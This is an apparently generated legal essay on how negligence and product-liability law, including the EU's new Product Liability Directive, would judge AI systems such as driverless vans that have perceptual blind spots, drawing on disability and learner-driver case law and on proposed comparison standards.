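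Article 11 keeps the development-risk defence, but the defence no longer depends only on what anyone could have discovered when the product first reached the market. The article also refers to the period in which the product was "within the manufacturer's control", and a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, even if it never does. Because the article joins the two periods with "or", a manufacturer may claim that it can choose the earlier one. That would make the reference to control almost pointless, so courts will probably require the defect to have stayed undiscoverable for as long as the manufacturer had control, at least until the accident.

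Suppose a maker sells a van in March 2027 and keeps the ability to update it. The van has a weakness that nobody can discover until January 2028. The maker starts work on a fix at once, but the van hits somebody in February, and the fix isn't released until April. On this reading the defence fails, because Article 11 allows no time for writing and testing a fix. In negligence, the result would depend on what the maker did in the weeks before the collision, including whether it warned its customers.

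A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Under the directive that the European Parliament and Council adopted, it loses this defence if the cause is software within its control or a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". According to the preamble, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could supply a necessary update and doesn't may have to pay for the resulting injuries.

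Article 7 also protects makers by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one, or a better version of its software, comes out later. If the 2028 van perceives well when facing the sun, that alone doesn't make the 2027 model defective. It is harder to distinguish an improvement from an update that safety requires. An update that makes the van park more neatly is an improvement, but one that stops it missing 1 pedestrian in 20 looks necessary, especially if the maker's own tests show the danger. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the courts will have to work out when software faults justify compensation.

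Some AI systems only report what they detect, and the directive may not cover all of those reports. Wagner points out that the directive still does not treat information as a product, so a chatbot that gives dangerously wrong medical advice would not create liability under the new German law. A van's failure to detect a pedestrian is clearly a failure of software rather than information. The distinction is less clear for a program that reads a scan and reports "no tumour", because its developer might argue that the report is information. The patient could answer that the software failed at the task it was sold to do, which seems more convincing for a dedicated scan reader than for a general chatbot.

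### Which countries have acted

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass laws applying the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Hungary finished in December 2025, followed by Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), the German parliament passed its law on October 8, and the official gazette published it on October 27. As of December 4, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament.

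Several other countries seem likely to be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Finland has long excluded the development-risk defence, and its justice ministry has consulted on a proposal to keep excluding it (Oikeusministeriö, 2026). Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 directive but has not announced what it will do now. Hungary limits the defence for medicines, and Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries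 whose draft laws keep the defence.

A country could propose abolishing the defence for driverless vehicles, but it would have to justify the change on public interest grounds and notify the Commission. German law already treats genetic engineering more strictly because its risks are hard to foresee, and the same could be argued about AI. Wagner opposes any further exceptions, arguing that if the defence is wrong, it is wrong for every product. The directive does not let a country newly abolish it for all products. Whether a country keeps the defence matters little for a documented blind spot, since the defence should fail there anyway.

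England, Scotland and Wales keep the 1987 Act for now. Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, so the same van could eventually be subject to different rules in Belfast and Birmingham. Faegre Drinker reported no significant progress in Northern Ireland by June.

### Judging by the knowledge of the time

A court judges negligence by what people could reasonably have known when they acted, so negligence needs no separate development-risk defence. In October 1947 Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield and were left paralysed from the waist down. The hospital had stored glass ampoules of their spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the court accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The profession did not learn of this danger until 1951.

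In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that carried on in the same way after the warning could expect to be found negligent.

The delivery company can't use *Roe* to defend itself based on what people knew when it bought the vans. The woman's complaint is that the company sent a van out on a particular evening, and by then it had the test results.

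The maker's duty also continues after the sale. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), a wheel came off an Austin Allegro on a motorway. British Leyland had already learned of many similar failures and had told its dealers but not the cars' owners. An English judge held the company negligent. In America, under *Feldman*, a manufacturer that learns of a danger after a sale may have to take reasonable steps to tell its customers. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a reasonable seller would give such a warning if the risk is substantial, the seller can identify the people who need to know, they probably don't know already, the warning can reach them and they can act on it, and the danger is serious enough to justify the effort.

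A maker that updates its vans over the air will usually meet most of those conditions, because it knows where the vans are and can send every operator a message overnight. It can often send a repair the same way. American law requires recalls less readily. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if a regulator ordered the recall or the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. Whether a court would treat a software repair as a recall is unsettled. The case for requiring a repair is much stronger when the repair costs almost nothing to install than when thousands of vans have to return to a garage.

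Updates can also create new dangers, so a maker can't rely on tests it ran before launch. Suppose it releases new software every two weeks, and each release has a 2% chance of making the vans noticeably worse at detecting some kind of pedestrian. The chance of at least one such release in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. A careful maker would repeat its low-sun tests before every release and monitor the fleet's records afterwards.

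A software update cannot add radar to an old van, but even if the cameras themselves are the problem, it may be able to prevent the van from driving toward a low sun. A maker that knows about the danger and could install that restriction overnight would have to explain why it didn't.

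## Whether a limited actor is held to a lower standard

The delivery company could also argue that its van did everything a van with such cameras can do. The van could not detect the woman, and it seems harsh to call anyone careless for not reacting to something they could not perceive. People with poor sight have made that argument in court since at least the 1860s.

### Blind pedestrians

Courts compare a blind person's conduct with that of a reasonable person who is also blind. Section 283C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts states this rule for physical disabilities generally, and section 11 of the Restatement (Third) keeps it. In *Bernard v. Russell* (1960), Chief Justice Kenison of the Supreme Court of New Hampshire described this as the ordinary standard applied to special circumstances, not a different one.

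Most of these cases concern contributory negligence, an injured person's failure to take reasonable care for their own safety. It once defeated a claim completely, but in most American states it now only reduces the damages.

A careful blind person often has to take precautions that a sighted person need not. In July 1921, Robert Fraser, a teenager blind from birth, walked quickly across a Philadelphia street to a cigar store without a cane. He missed the shop's step, tripped on the stone edging of a cellar entrance and fell through the open door. A jury found for him and his father, but the Superior Court of Pennsylvania ruled against them in *Fraser v. Freedman* (1925). The judges wrote that a blind person owes the ordinary standard of care, not a higher one, but has to meet it through "other senses and other means".

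William Poyner could see only six to eight feet ahead and used neither a cane nor a guide dog. In August 1993 he was walking along a raised platform in Washington, D.C., relying on a row of bushes to stop him at the edge. When someone called his name from the street, he turned his head, kept walking and fell where a bush was missing. In *Poyner v. Loftus* (1997), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals held that no impartial jury could find he had taken reasonable care.

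Using a cane can preserve a blind plaintiff's claim even when it doesn't prevent the accident. The blind man in *Davis v. Feinstein* (1952) fell into a cellar much as Fraser had, but he carried a white cane, and Pennsylvania's supreme court left it to the jury to decide whether his efforts were adequate. In *Coker v. McDonald's* (1987), a Delaware court expected a blind woman with a cane and a companion to discover obvious obstacles only "to the extent these aids permit".

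Caldwell (2024), in *A Disability-Inclusive Theory of “Ordinary” Care*, quotes a comment in the Restatement (Third) under which a disabled person is negligent to attempt an activity at all if it remains too risky even with precautions.

### Learner drivers

Courts are less forgiving of inexperience. In the English case of *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mr Nettleship agreed to teach his friend Mrs Weston to drive, but only after checking her insurance, according to Malcomson's summary of the case. She failed to straighten the wheel after a bend and hit a lamp-post, and he fractured his knee. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, qualified driver, even toward an instructor who knew she was a learner. He recovered half his damages because he shared the blame.

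Australian courts once held an unskilled driver to a lower standard of care toward a passenger who had agreed to supervise. The High Court of Australia ended that exception in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008).

Junior doctors get no allowance for inexperience either. In *Wilsher v Essex AHA*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard, but found that he had met it by asking a senior colleague to check his work. He was expected to recognise when he needed help from someone more skilled.

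### Dorfman's explanation

In *Negligence and Accommodation*, Dorfman (2017) argues that whether people should get an allowance for their limitations depends on whom they endanger, which is why a blind pedestrian gets one and a learner driver doesn't. Courts generally take disabilities into account when they ask whether injured people took care for their own safety, but they hold people who injure others to a fixed standard.

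The leading American texts that Dorfman checked cite more than thirty cases about disabled claimants but only three about disabled people who had hurt someone else. In two of those three, the courts made no allowance for the person's limitation. A Maryland court said short drivers must be more watchful than tall ones. A Pennsylvania court held that driving when you cannot see a bicycle until it is ten feet away is no better than driving with both hands off the wheel.

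Dorfman argues that one person's life and limb matter more than another's freedom of action, so treating the two people as equals requires the one creating the danger to adapt. A simpler explanation is that carelessness with other people's safety is wrong, while carelessness with one's own is foolish. According to a review of the article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, Dorfman's answer is that care for oneself and care for others depend on each other. The danger of a ditch depends on whether passers-by can see it, so someone who digs one has to allow for those who can't.

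On Dorfman's account, the limits of the van's cameras do not lower the standard of care for the delivery company. If the woman on the crossing had poor sight, the company would have to allow for that without expecting her to make up for what its cameras miss.

### Cases that do not fit

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Merkley v. Schramm* (1966) fits this account least well. Richard Schramm lived in a Milwaukee rooming house and had tunnel vision, so he could see only a 15-degree cone straight ahead. He was walking down a dim hall at his normal pace or slightly faster, with his left hand on the wall, turning his eyes from side to side, when he bumped into another lodger and injured her. She was bending low in her doorway in dark clothes.

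An electrical engineer admitted at the trial that someone at Schramm's end of the hall could have seen a person outside her room, so a man with full vision might well have lost the case. The court compared Schramm with a prudent person who had tunnel vision and, with three judges dissenting, upheld a finding that he was not negligent. Dorfman calls the court's reading of the rule "exacting" because it required extra effort from Schramm. The court's wording supports that description, but its decision still made an allowance for the limited vision of a man who had hurt somebody else.

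In *Roberts v. State of Louisiana* (1981), Mike Burson, a blind man who ran a concession stand in a post office, was walking to the toilets without his cane when he knocked down 75-year-old William Roberts. The Louisiana Court of Appeal held Burson to the standard of a prudent blind person and found no negligence. It relied partly on evidence of custom, namely an official's estimate that nine in ten blind stand operators leave their canes behind in familiar places. The decision carries less weight than *Merkley* because Roberts sued the state, not Burson, and Louisiana's supreme court later decided the case on another ground.

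Courts also make allowances for children who injure others. In *McHale v Watson* (1966), Australia's highest court judged a 12-year-old boy by what could be expected at his age (Dietrich and Field, 2017, *The 'Reasonable Tort Victim'*). But a 15-year-old who drives a car is held to the standard of a competent adult driver.

Other cases make no allowance for the injured person's limitations. In most Australian states, statutes apply the same principles to the injured person and the defendant. In *Hodder*, a man with very poor sight and an intellectual disability dived into the shallow end of a public pool from a starting block that the council had carelessly put there. Two of the three appeal judges refused to take his physical disability into account. The third, Chief Justice Martin, objected that this approach assumed "a miracle of biblical proportions". One of the two who refused still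 found that the man had not been careless, which suggests she was not entirely comfortable with the rule.

The activity may matter as much as who gets hurt. Schramm and Burson were walking indoors, while the defendants who got no allowance were driving. Dorfman rejects this explanation, pointing out that courts do make allowances for disabled drivers who are the injured party, and that nobody has a clear theory of which activities count as essential. Too few reported cases involve disabled defendants to settle the disagreement.

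It makes no difference for the van, which endangers other people by driving. It could matter for a robot that carries linen along a hospital corridor at walking pace. Even then, the hospital would have to explain why its robot should be treated as leniently as a man who had to use the hall because his room had no bathroom.

### Losing control at the wheel

A driver who collapses without warning is not negligent. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an undiagnosed illness had starved his brain of glucose. He had had trouble earlier in the journey, but the illness kept him from realising anything was wrong. The English Court of Appeal found no negligence because he neither knew nor should have known about his condition.

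A driver who knows she has a condition that could impair her driving may be careless in choosing to drive at all. Wisconsin's supreme court applied this reasoning to a sudden delusion in *Breunig v. American Family Ins. Co.* (1970). It accepted that a delusion could excuse a driver who had no warning of it, but upheld the verdict against this driver's insurer because she had experienced mental disturbances before.

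Driving with a known condition is not always careless, though. In *Hammontree v Jenner* (1971), a Californian with epilepsy had gone years without a seizure while taking medication, then had one at the wheel and crashed into a bicycle shop. The jury found that he had not been negligent, and the appeal court refused to hold him liable without fault.

Dietrich and Field explain the difference with the example of a disabled skier who hits an object on a badly groomed slope. If the complaint is that she should not have chosen that slope, her disability is a fact that a reasonable person would have considered before setting off. If the complaint is that she failed to swerve, a court can take her disability into account only by lowering the standard. The woman on the crossing is complaining about the decision to send out the van, so its cameras' blindness supports her case and does not provide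 a defence.

The driver in *Mansfield* also resembles Tesla's software in the crashes where the software failed to detect that its cameras had lost visibility. A manufacturer might be excused the first time its detection system failed in a way nobody could have expected, but it can learn from thousands of cars, so it can't use that excuse for long.

### Stopping within the distance seen

Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should go slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Many American states have a similar rule, known as "assured clear distance ahead". English judges treat the principle as strong guidance, not an absolute rule, and American courts make exceptions for sudden emergencies.

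The distance a vehicle needs to stop is:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Assume that every vehicle brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and that the van reacts a second faster than a person.

| Driver | Can reliably see | Reaction time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in fog | 40 m | 1.5 s | 34 mph |
| Van in the same fog | 20 m | 0.5 s | 30 mph |
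| Van facing a low sun | 10 m | 0.5 s | 20 mph |

In fog, the van sees half as far as the person but can go almost as fast because it starts braking sooner. The requirement to stop in time is the same for both, and their abilities determine only how fast each can go.

The rule works well for people because a driver in fog knows that visibility is poor. An automated van facing a low sun may classify the next hundred metres of road as clear when a pedestrian is standing there. Its safe speed therefore depends on the distance at which it detects almost every pedestrian, which may be much shorter than the distance its cameras appear to cover. If it misses 1 pedestrian in 20 at every distance, slowing down may make injuries less severe but will not satisfy the rule.

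### The argument for judging a system by its own abilities

The case for a capability-relative standard runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody is careless for failing to do the impossible.
2. A system with a perceptual blind spot cannot detect what falls inside it, however hard anyone tries at the time.
3. Failing to detect a pedestrian there is therefore not careless in itself.
4. The people in charge can still take precautions suited to the system's limits.
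5. Courts judge blind pedestrians by their precautions, and they should treat similar cases alike.
6. A deployer should therefore be liable only if it took less care than a prudent operator of the same system would have taken.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true only at the moment of the accident, because the company could have kept the van in the depot, just as a driver who knows he has seizures can take a taxi. The fifth is the weakest, because the blind pedestrians in most of these cases endangered only themselves.

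The words "same system" in the conclusion are also a problem, because they can excuse the company for choosing a worse system. Suppose the company saves $100,000 by buying vans with weaker cameras, and the weakness leads to $400,000 of injuries that careful routing could not prevent. A prudent operator of those vans would have caused the same injuries, so the company keeps its saving and the victims bear the loss. A supporter of the argument can reply that a prudent operator would have bought better vans. That seems right, but it compares the company with an operator that does not have the same limitations.

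### The argument for a fixed standard

The opposing argument starts with the pedestrian:

1. Being hit by a van hurts just as much whether or not the van could see, and a pedestrian can't tell from the kerb which vans see badly.
2. The company chose the van, sent it out and earns money from its rounds.
3. If weak cameras lowered the standard, pedestrians would have to watch out for the van or accept more injuries.
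4. The company can avoid falling short by restricting the van or leaving it in the depot.
5. The company should therefore owe pedestrians the same safety as anyone else who drives there, whatever its vans can see.

The Jotwell review discusses *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the classic English case on the objective standard. Menlove stacked his hay so badly that it caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages, and he argued that he had used his best judgement. According to the review, if the court had accepted this argument, his neighbours would have had to adjust their own level of care to his incompetence.

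In *Nettleship*, Lord Justice Megaw also preferred a predictable standard to one that varied with each driver's experience. This argument is less persuasive for machines, because engineers can test a software version more easily than a court can measure a learner's skill. Dorfman notes that some law-and-economics scholars think big data could make personal standards practical even for people. But under such standards, the operator of a fleet running three software versions would owe three different levels of care to pedestrians on the same street.

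The argument's most vulnerable premise is the fourth. The company can always leave a van in the depot, but somebody may badly need what it carries. Demanding the same performance from every system would also mean rejecting some for weaknesses that hurt nobody.

### Glass, fog and an emergency

The linen robot's weakness can be harmless. Suppose the robot weighs 40 kilograms and its laser scanner can't detect glass doors. At 1.5 metres per second it hits a door with 45 joules of energy. At 0.3 metres per second it hits with only 1.8 joules, and a soft bumper can stop it at first touch without damage. A prudent hospital that knew about the scanner would choose the lower speed, which satisfies the capability-relative standard. Under a fixed standard, the robot fails if it has to see what a porter would see, but passes if it only has to avoid hurting people and breaking doors. The second version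 is more sensible, because the bumper lets the robot detect doors safely by touch, as a cane does for a blind person.

In fog, the two standards often lead to the same result. Both allow the van to drive at 30 mph if it can stop in time. But if it can see only 5 metres, it would have to slow to about 12 mph, and on a fast road another vehicle might hit it from behind. The company might say that 12 mph was the best such a van could do. That defence would fail under a fixed standard, because a van that can only go that slowly should not be on a fast road. A strict supporter of the capability-relative standard could agree, since a prudent operator would have checked the forecast. If the fog comes down during the journey, the company needs to have planned a safe way for the van to leave the road.

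A fixed standard works less well in emergencies. Suppose an earthquake cuts off a hospital, and the only specialist help with chest scans is an AI system that misses 15 collapsed lungs in every 100. A radiologist would miss 5, and the doctors on the ward would miss 40. If the hospital switched the system off because it fell short of a radiologist, the ward doctors would miss 25 more collapsed lungs in every 100 than the system would have.

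Courts can avoid that result without lowering the standard for weak systems. Dietrich and Field treat an emergency as one of the circumstances that anyone might have to act in, so a court would ask what a reasonable hospital would do with no radiologist. In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firemen had to free a woman trapped under a vehicle. The lorry built to carry their heavy jack was out, so they carried it on another lorry that had no way to secure it, and the jack slipped and injured a fireman. The Court of Appeal found no negligence because a life was at stake. Lord Justice Denning said the fireman would have won if they had been on an ordinary commercial journey.

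Denning also thought fire engines should not run red lights, because the risk was too great. That makes it harder to defend a driverless lorry that carries insulin through thick fog, since the people it might hit gain nothing from the delivery. The emergency must also be genuine, so a hospital that dismissed its night radiologist to save money could not rely on the resulting shortage. *Wilsher* suggests a hospital may also be directly liable for providing too little skill.

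### People who depend on the product

Blind people have a reason to ask others to accept some risk, and that reason does not apply to a van. The legal scholar Jacobus tenBroek, who was blind, argued in 1966 that disabled people have a right to live in the world. Caldwell quotes his description of a blind man who travels to work without a dog, cane or guide, if he prefers, because he shares the streets with everyone else. If courts required blind people to avoid everything that a sighted person would avoid, many would have to stay at home. A van is not harmed by staying in its depot. The company can also replace the van's cameras, an option blind people do not have with their eyes.

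But the people who use these products do have a claim to take part in public life. A woman who cannot see well enough to drive may depend on a driverless shuttle to get to work, and she will be stranded if the operator suspends it whenever the sun is low. Her interest counts toward the value of the trip and is a good reason to provide a human driver at those times.

It is a much weaker reason to lower the standard owed to pedestrians, some of whom are disabled too. Caldwell cites a finding that pedestrians in wheelchairs were 36% more likely than others to die in collisions with cars, perhaps partly because drivers are less likely to see them. A shuttle that was also less likely to detect people in wheelchairs would endanger them while taking disabled passengers to work.

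*Nettleship* points to a better compromise. Learners have to practise on real roads, and the court did not forbid that. It made them liable for the harm they caused, which their insurance would usually cover. Similarly, a shuttle company could run a valuable service and pay for the injuries it causes.

A legislature could instead shift some of the burden onto other road users. The District of Columbia Code's *Safety standards for drivers of motor vehicles* requires drivers to take "all necessary precautions" around a blind pedestrian with a white cane. A similar law for driverless vans would make pedestrians take extra care for a delivery company's benefit, which is much harder to justify.

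The users' claim is most persuasive when they bear the risk themselves. Suppose a blind man walks with a cane and a phone app that describes the street, and he falls into a trench that neither detected. If he sues the contractor who dug it, a court following *Coker* would ask what a prudent blind person using those aids would have discovered, so the app's blind spot would help his case, though it would not help the app's developer if he sued the developer too.

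### The same safety through different precautions

Some disability cases suggest a way to combine the two standards. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Lisowski v. Milwaukee Automobile Mutual Insurance* (1962), a driver disabled by polio had hit a five-year-old boy. The trial judge told the jury that the driver owed "a greater degree of care" because of his disability. The supreme court disapproved of that wording. It explained that a disabled driver may have to do more to exercise ordinary care, but owes only ordinary care. The driver still lost because he had not kept a proper lookout, a failure unrelated to his disability.

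On this view, a system's abilities determine which precautions it needs, while the safety owed to others stays the same. A van with weak cameras may have to stay in the depot at sunset, even if a van with good radar can go out. The stopping-distance rule already works this way, and *Fraser* describes the same idea for pedestrians.

The approach can require more than the cheapest sensible fix. With the radar considered earlier, the company's vans would miss 1 pedestrian in 200 against a low sun, a large improvement but still 50 times the rate in ordinary light. The company would also have to change its timetable if pedestrians are entitled to the ordinary rate at all hours, but the radar may be enough if they are entitled only to what reasonable care would achieve. The combined view does not settle which level is right, because that depends on whom or what a court compares the van with.

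*Merkley* is still an exception, because the woman in the doorway got less protection from Schramm than she would have from a sighted neighbour. TenBroek's argument may justify that difference for a man walking through his own building, but it would not extend to a company's equipment.

Extra ability can raise what a court expects, even though a lack of ability does not lower it. Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third), courts take above-average skill or knowledge into account. A company whose vans have thermal cameras would struggle to defend switching the cameras off at sunset to save power, even though human drivers cannot see body heat.

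## Whom an AI system should be compared with

A court that refuses to lower the standard for a van with weak cameras still has to decide how safely the van should drive. It could compare the van with a careful human driver, the average driver on the road, or the best driving system on the market. The van may do well in one comparison and badly in another.

### An attentive human driver

Widen, who teaches law, and Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, want legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver" (*Winning the Imitation Game*, 2023). Under their proposal, a driving system is negligent if it drives in a way that would be negligent for an attentive, sober person, and its manufacturer pays for the harm.

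Suppose a car runs a red light while its only passenger is asleep, and kills someone on a crossing. Under ordinary negligence, the victim's family would only have to prove that an attentive driver would have stopped. They would not have to find the mistake in the software or propose a better design. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this makes negligence a cheaper way to deal with everyday collisions than product liability.

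Existing rules on shared blame would also still apply. If the victim had stepped out while looking at a phone, a jury could weigh that against the computer's driving, as it does with human drivers. In the United States, the federal government would continue to regulate vehicles and the states would continue to regulate drivers, including computers.

Human ability is a low standard for some tasks. Suppose a van's thermal cameras detect a pedestrian on an unlit road, but its software ignores the detection and the van hits the pedestrian. If an attentive driver might have hit the pedestrian too, the manufacturer would owe nothing under a human standard. A court could expect more from a van with better sensors, but it would then no longer be comparing the van with an ordinary driver.

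The proposal also focuses on the manufacturer, so the woman hit at sunset would still need an ordinary negligence claim against the delivery company for sending the van out.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) doubts that new technology often needs new statutes. Dickinson argues that courts can adapt general principles case by case, while early legislation tends to protect established companies and go out of date. This argument seems right for the delivery company, because a court can already judge its decision to send out the van. It is less convincing for the car that ran the red light, because American law is unclear about who, if anyone, is legally responsible for a computer's bad driving.

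### People judged against computers

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, starts from a different concern, that tort law discourages automation even where it would prevent accidents. If a human driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to prove negligence, but if a computer is driving, its supplier is probably strictly liable. Abbott therefore proposes that a supplier that can show its system is safer than a reasonable person should face only a negligence claim. The court would then examine what the computer did rather than how engineers had designed it.

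This would change less than it seems, since ideas of reasonableness already govern most American product liability. Abbott's case for the safety of machines also relies partly on a finding that 94% of crashes involve human error. A computer would not necessarily avoid all of those crashes, and it would make errors of its own.

In the second, more radical half of the proposal, Abbott would judge human drivers by what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people and practical to use instead. People could still drive, but they would pay for any crash that a computer would have avoided, even if they had done their best. Eventually courts would hold computers to the standard of other computers. Abbott expects that by then computers would cause so little harm that the rule would mainly make human drivers almost strictly liable.

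*Nettleship v Weston* gives this some support, because it held a learner driver liable even though she was doing her best. But a learner can become a competent driver, whereas nobody can learn to watch every direction at once. The argument for holding drivers liable anyway is that they chose to drive when a safer option was available. That is a fair argument in a city full of robotaxis, but it is weak in a village that has none.

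Abbott's rule would also have to distinguish between conditions. If computers drive better than people in clear weather but worse in fog, a court that judged a human driver in fog against a computer would be using the worse driver as its standard.

### An average of people and machines

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, thinks that comparing AI only with people sets the bar too low, and that there are often too few AI systems to compare with one another. Diamantis would instead consider a system negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same kind of thing.

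Suppose humans drive 90% of all miles and have 4 injury crashes per million, while AI systems drive 10% and have 2. The bar is then:

(0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 2) = 3.8

A system with 3 crashes per million miles passes. Years later, AI systems drive 80% of the miles and everyone's crash rates are the same as before:

(0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.4

The system with 3 crashes drives exactly as it did before, but it has failed the standard since AI systems began driving more than half of all miles.

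Diamantis sees three advantages in this standard. It becomes more demanding as AI improves and spreads, it works when only a few AI systems exist, and it encourages firms to release "all and only" the systems that make people safer overall.

That last claim depends on whom the new system replaces. A system with 3.9 crashes per million miles would fail a bar of 3.8, but it would make the roads slightly safer if it replaced only human drivers, who have 4. A system with 2.3 would pass a bar of 2.4, but it would make the roads more dangerous if it replaced only other AI systems, which have 2. The average is the right bar if the new system replaces human and AI driving in proportion to how much each group drives.

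The rule also gives companies odd incentives near the bar. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, with an average loss of $50,000 per crash, would have 390 crashes and pay $19.5 million at a rate of 3.9 crashes per million miles, but at 3.7 it would have 370 crashes and pay nothing. If a $100,000 repair would cut the rate from 3.7 to 3, preventing 70 crashes, the rule gives the company no reason to make it until the bar comes down. Under the Hand formula, failing to make that repair would plainly be negligent.

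In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, the interviewer asks whether a company would escape liability even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that the system beat the baseline. Diamantis says yes. Under that standard, the woman on the crossing would lose her case because the vans drive well in other situations.

The figures can also take a long time to collect. A fleet with a true rate of 3 would need to drive roughly 20 million miles to be reliably distinguished from one with a rate of 3.8. Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Koopman and Widen cite figures of about one death per 74 million miles in America and one per 192 million in Britain. A company that changes its software every two weeks may never drive that far with a single version.

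### The best system available

A stricter rule would compare each system with the safest one the company could have bought. This would stop a company from using its choice of weak cameras as an excuse.

There may be no single best system, however. Suppose system A has 9 crashes per million miles in fog and 2.2 elsewhere, while system B has 12 in fog and 1.8 elsewhere. If 2% of miles are in fog, A has about 2.3 crashes per million miles overall and B has 2.0. Whichever system a company buys, someone injured in the conditions where it performs worse than the other could argue that the company should have bought the other.

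Some deployers may also be unable to get the best system. A robotaxi company that developed its own software may refuse to sell it, or the price may be more than a small charity that drives patients to hospital can afford. Treating everyone but the leader as negligent would come close to imposing strict liability on the rest of the industry.

A better system is more useful as evidence that a particular precaution was possible than as an overall standard. If system A handles fog better than system B because of a $2,000 sensor that would also fit B, a person injured by B can ask why the company did not buy that sensor, without having to prove that A is better overall.

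### Does a better average excuse the fog?

System B has the kind of blind spot that an average conceals. Human drivers on the same roads have 8 crashes per million miles in fog and 4 overall. Over 100 million miles, 2 million of them in fog, the expected numbers of crashes are:

| Who drives | In fog | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 16 | 384 | 400 |
| AI everywhere | 24 | 176 | 200 |
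| People in fog, AI elsewhere | 16 | 176 | 192 |

AI halves the total number of crashes but causes 50% more crashes in fog than human drivers do. If the company can use human drivers when fog is forecast, it avoids 8 crashes and keeps the full benefit of AI in other conditions. As with the hospital's scans of patients with metal implants, the 200 crashes already prevented do not justify those 8.

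The company might still have a defence based on cost. If human drivers cost an extra 50 cents a mile, using them in fog costs $1 million, or $125,000 for each crash avoided. Under the Hand formula, that expense is justified if the average fog crash causes more than $125,000 in harm. If fog comes down without warning and nobody can take over, the company has a better argument for relying on its average crash rate, because the choice may then be between 200 crashes and 400.

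The result of Diamantis's rule depends on what counts as the same kind of conduct. If the conduct is driving, B easily passes, with 2 crashes per million miles against a bar of 3.8. If the conduct is driving in fog, and AI systems like B drive 10% of the foggy miles, the bar is (0.9 × 8) + (0.1 × 12) = 8.4, and B fails with 12 crashes per million miles.

Dividing the record by condition seems the better reading, but it creates a new problem once AI does most of the driving. If systems like B drive 80% of foggy miles, the allowed crash rate in fog rises to 11.2 per million miles. A new system with a rate of 11 would then pass, although human drivers have a rate of only 8. The standard should become stricter over time, but here it becomes more lenient because most of the industry has the same blind spot. Hand's warning in *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole industry may lag behind applies here too.

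The human-driver comparison avoids that problem, but someone injured in fog would still have to prove what a human driver would have done in her crash. Human drivers would have had 16 crashes in the fog where B had 24, so on these figures they would have avoided at least 8 of the 24, or one in three. That is not enough to prove that a human driver would probably have avoided hers. Attentive drivers should have avoided more, because the 16 includes crashes by drunk or distracted drivers. If attentive drivers would have had fewer than 12 crashes, they would have avoided more than half of B's. Otherwise she needs evidence about the crash itself, such as what the van's sensors recorded.

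Courts and companies should not wait for crash statistics to reveal this sort of weakness. B would have to drive about 2.5 million miles in fog, and so about 125 million miles in total, before anyone could distinguish its crash rate in fog from the human rate with reasonable confidence. Tests on a closed track could find the problem much sooner.

### Like-for-like comparisons

Comparing an AI system with the average person can mislead even when the system has no blind spot. Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles on easy roads and 6 on difficult ones, and drive the same number of miles on each, so their average is 4. A robotaxi company that stays on easy roads and has 3 crashes per million miles can advertise a crash rate 25% lower than that of human drivers, even though its rate is 50% higher than theirs on easy roads.

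Roads differ enough in risk to affect the comparison. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, notes that people's driving also varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

The car can also distort the comparison. Self-driving cars are usually newer than the average car and have better brakes and crash-avoidance equipment. Koopman and Widen describe a study by Goodall (2023) in which drivers of one kind of partly automated car had an estimated 11% more crashes with the automation on than with it off. The cars still appeared much safer than the American fleet as a whole, most of which lacked comparable safety equipment. To isolate the effect of the software, one has to compare its driving with a person's in the same car on the same roads.

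Companies should not exclude crashes from the comparison just because another driver was mainly to blame. If a robotaxi brakes for no visible reason and another car hits it from behind, the law may blame the other driver. But if robotaxis are in twice as many of these crashes as ordinary cars, they have made the roads more dangerous. Koopman and Widen therefore propose publishing two comparisons, one for crashes that were the AI's fault and one for all crashes.

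### Lives saved and risks moved

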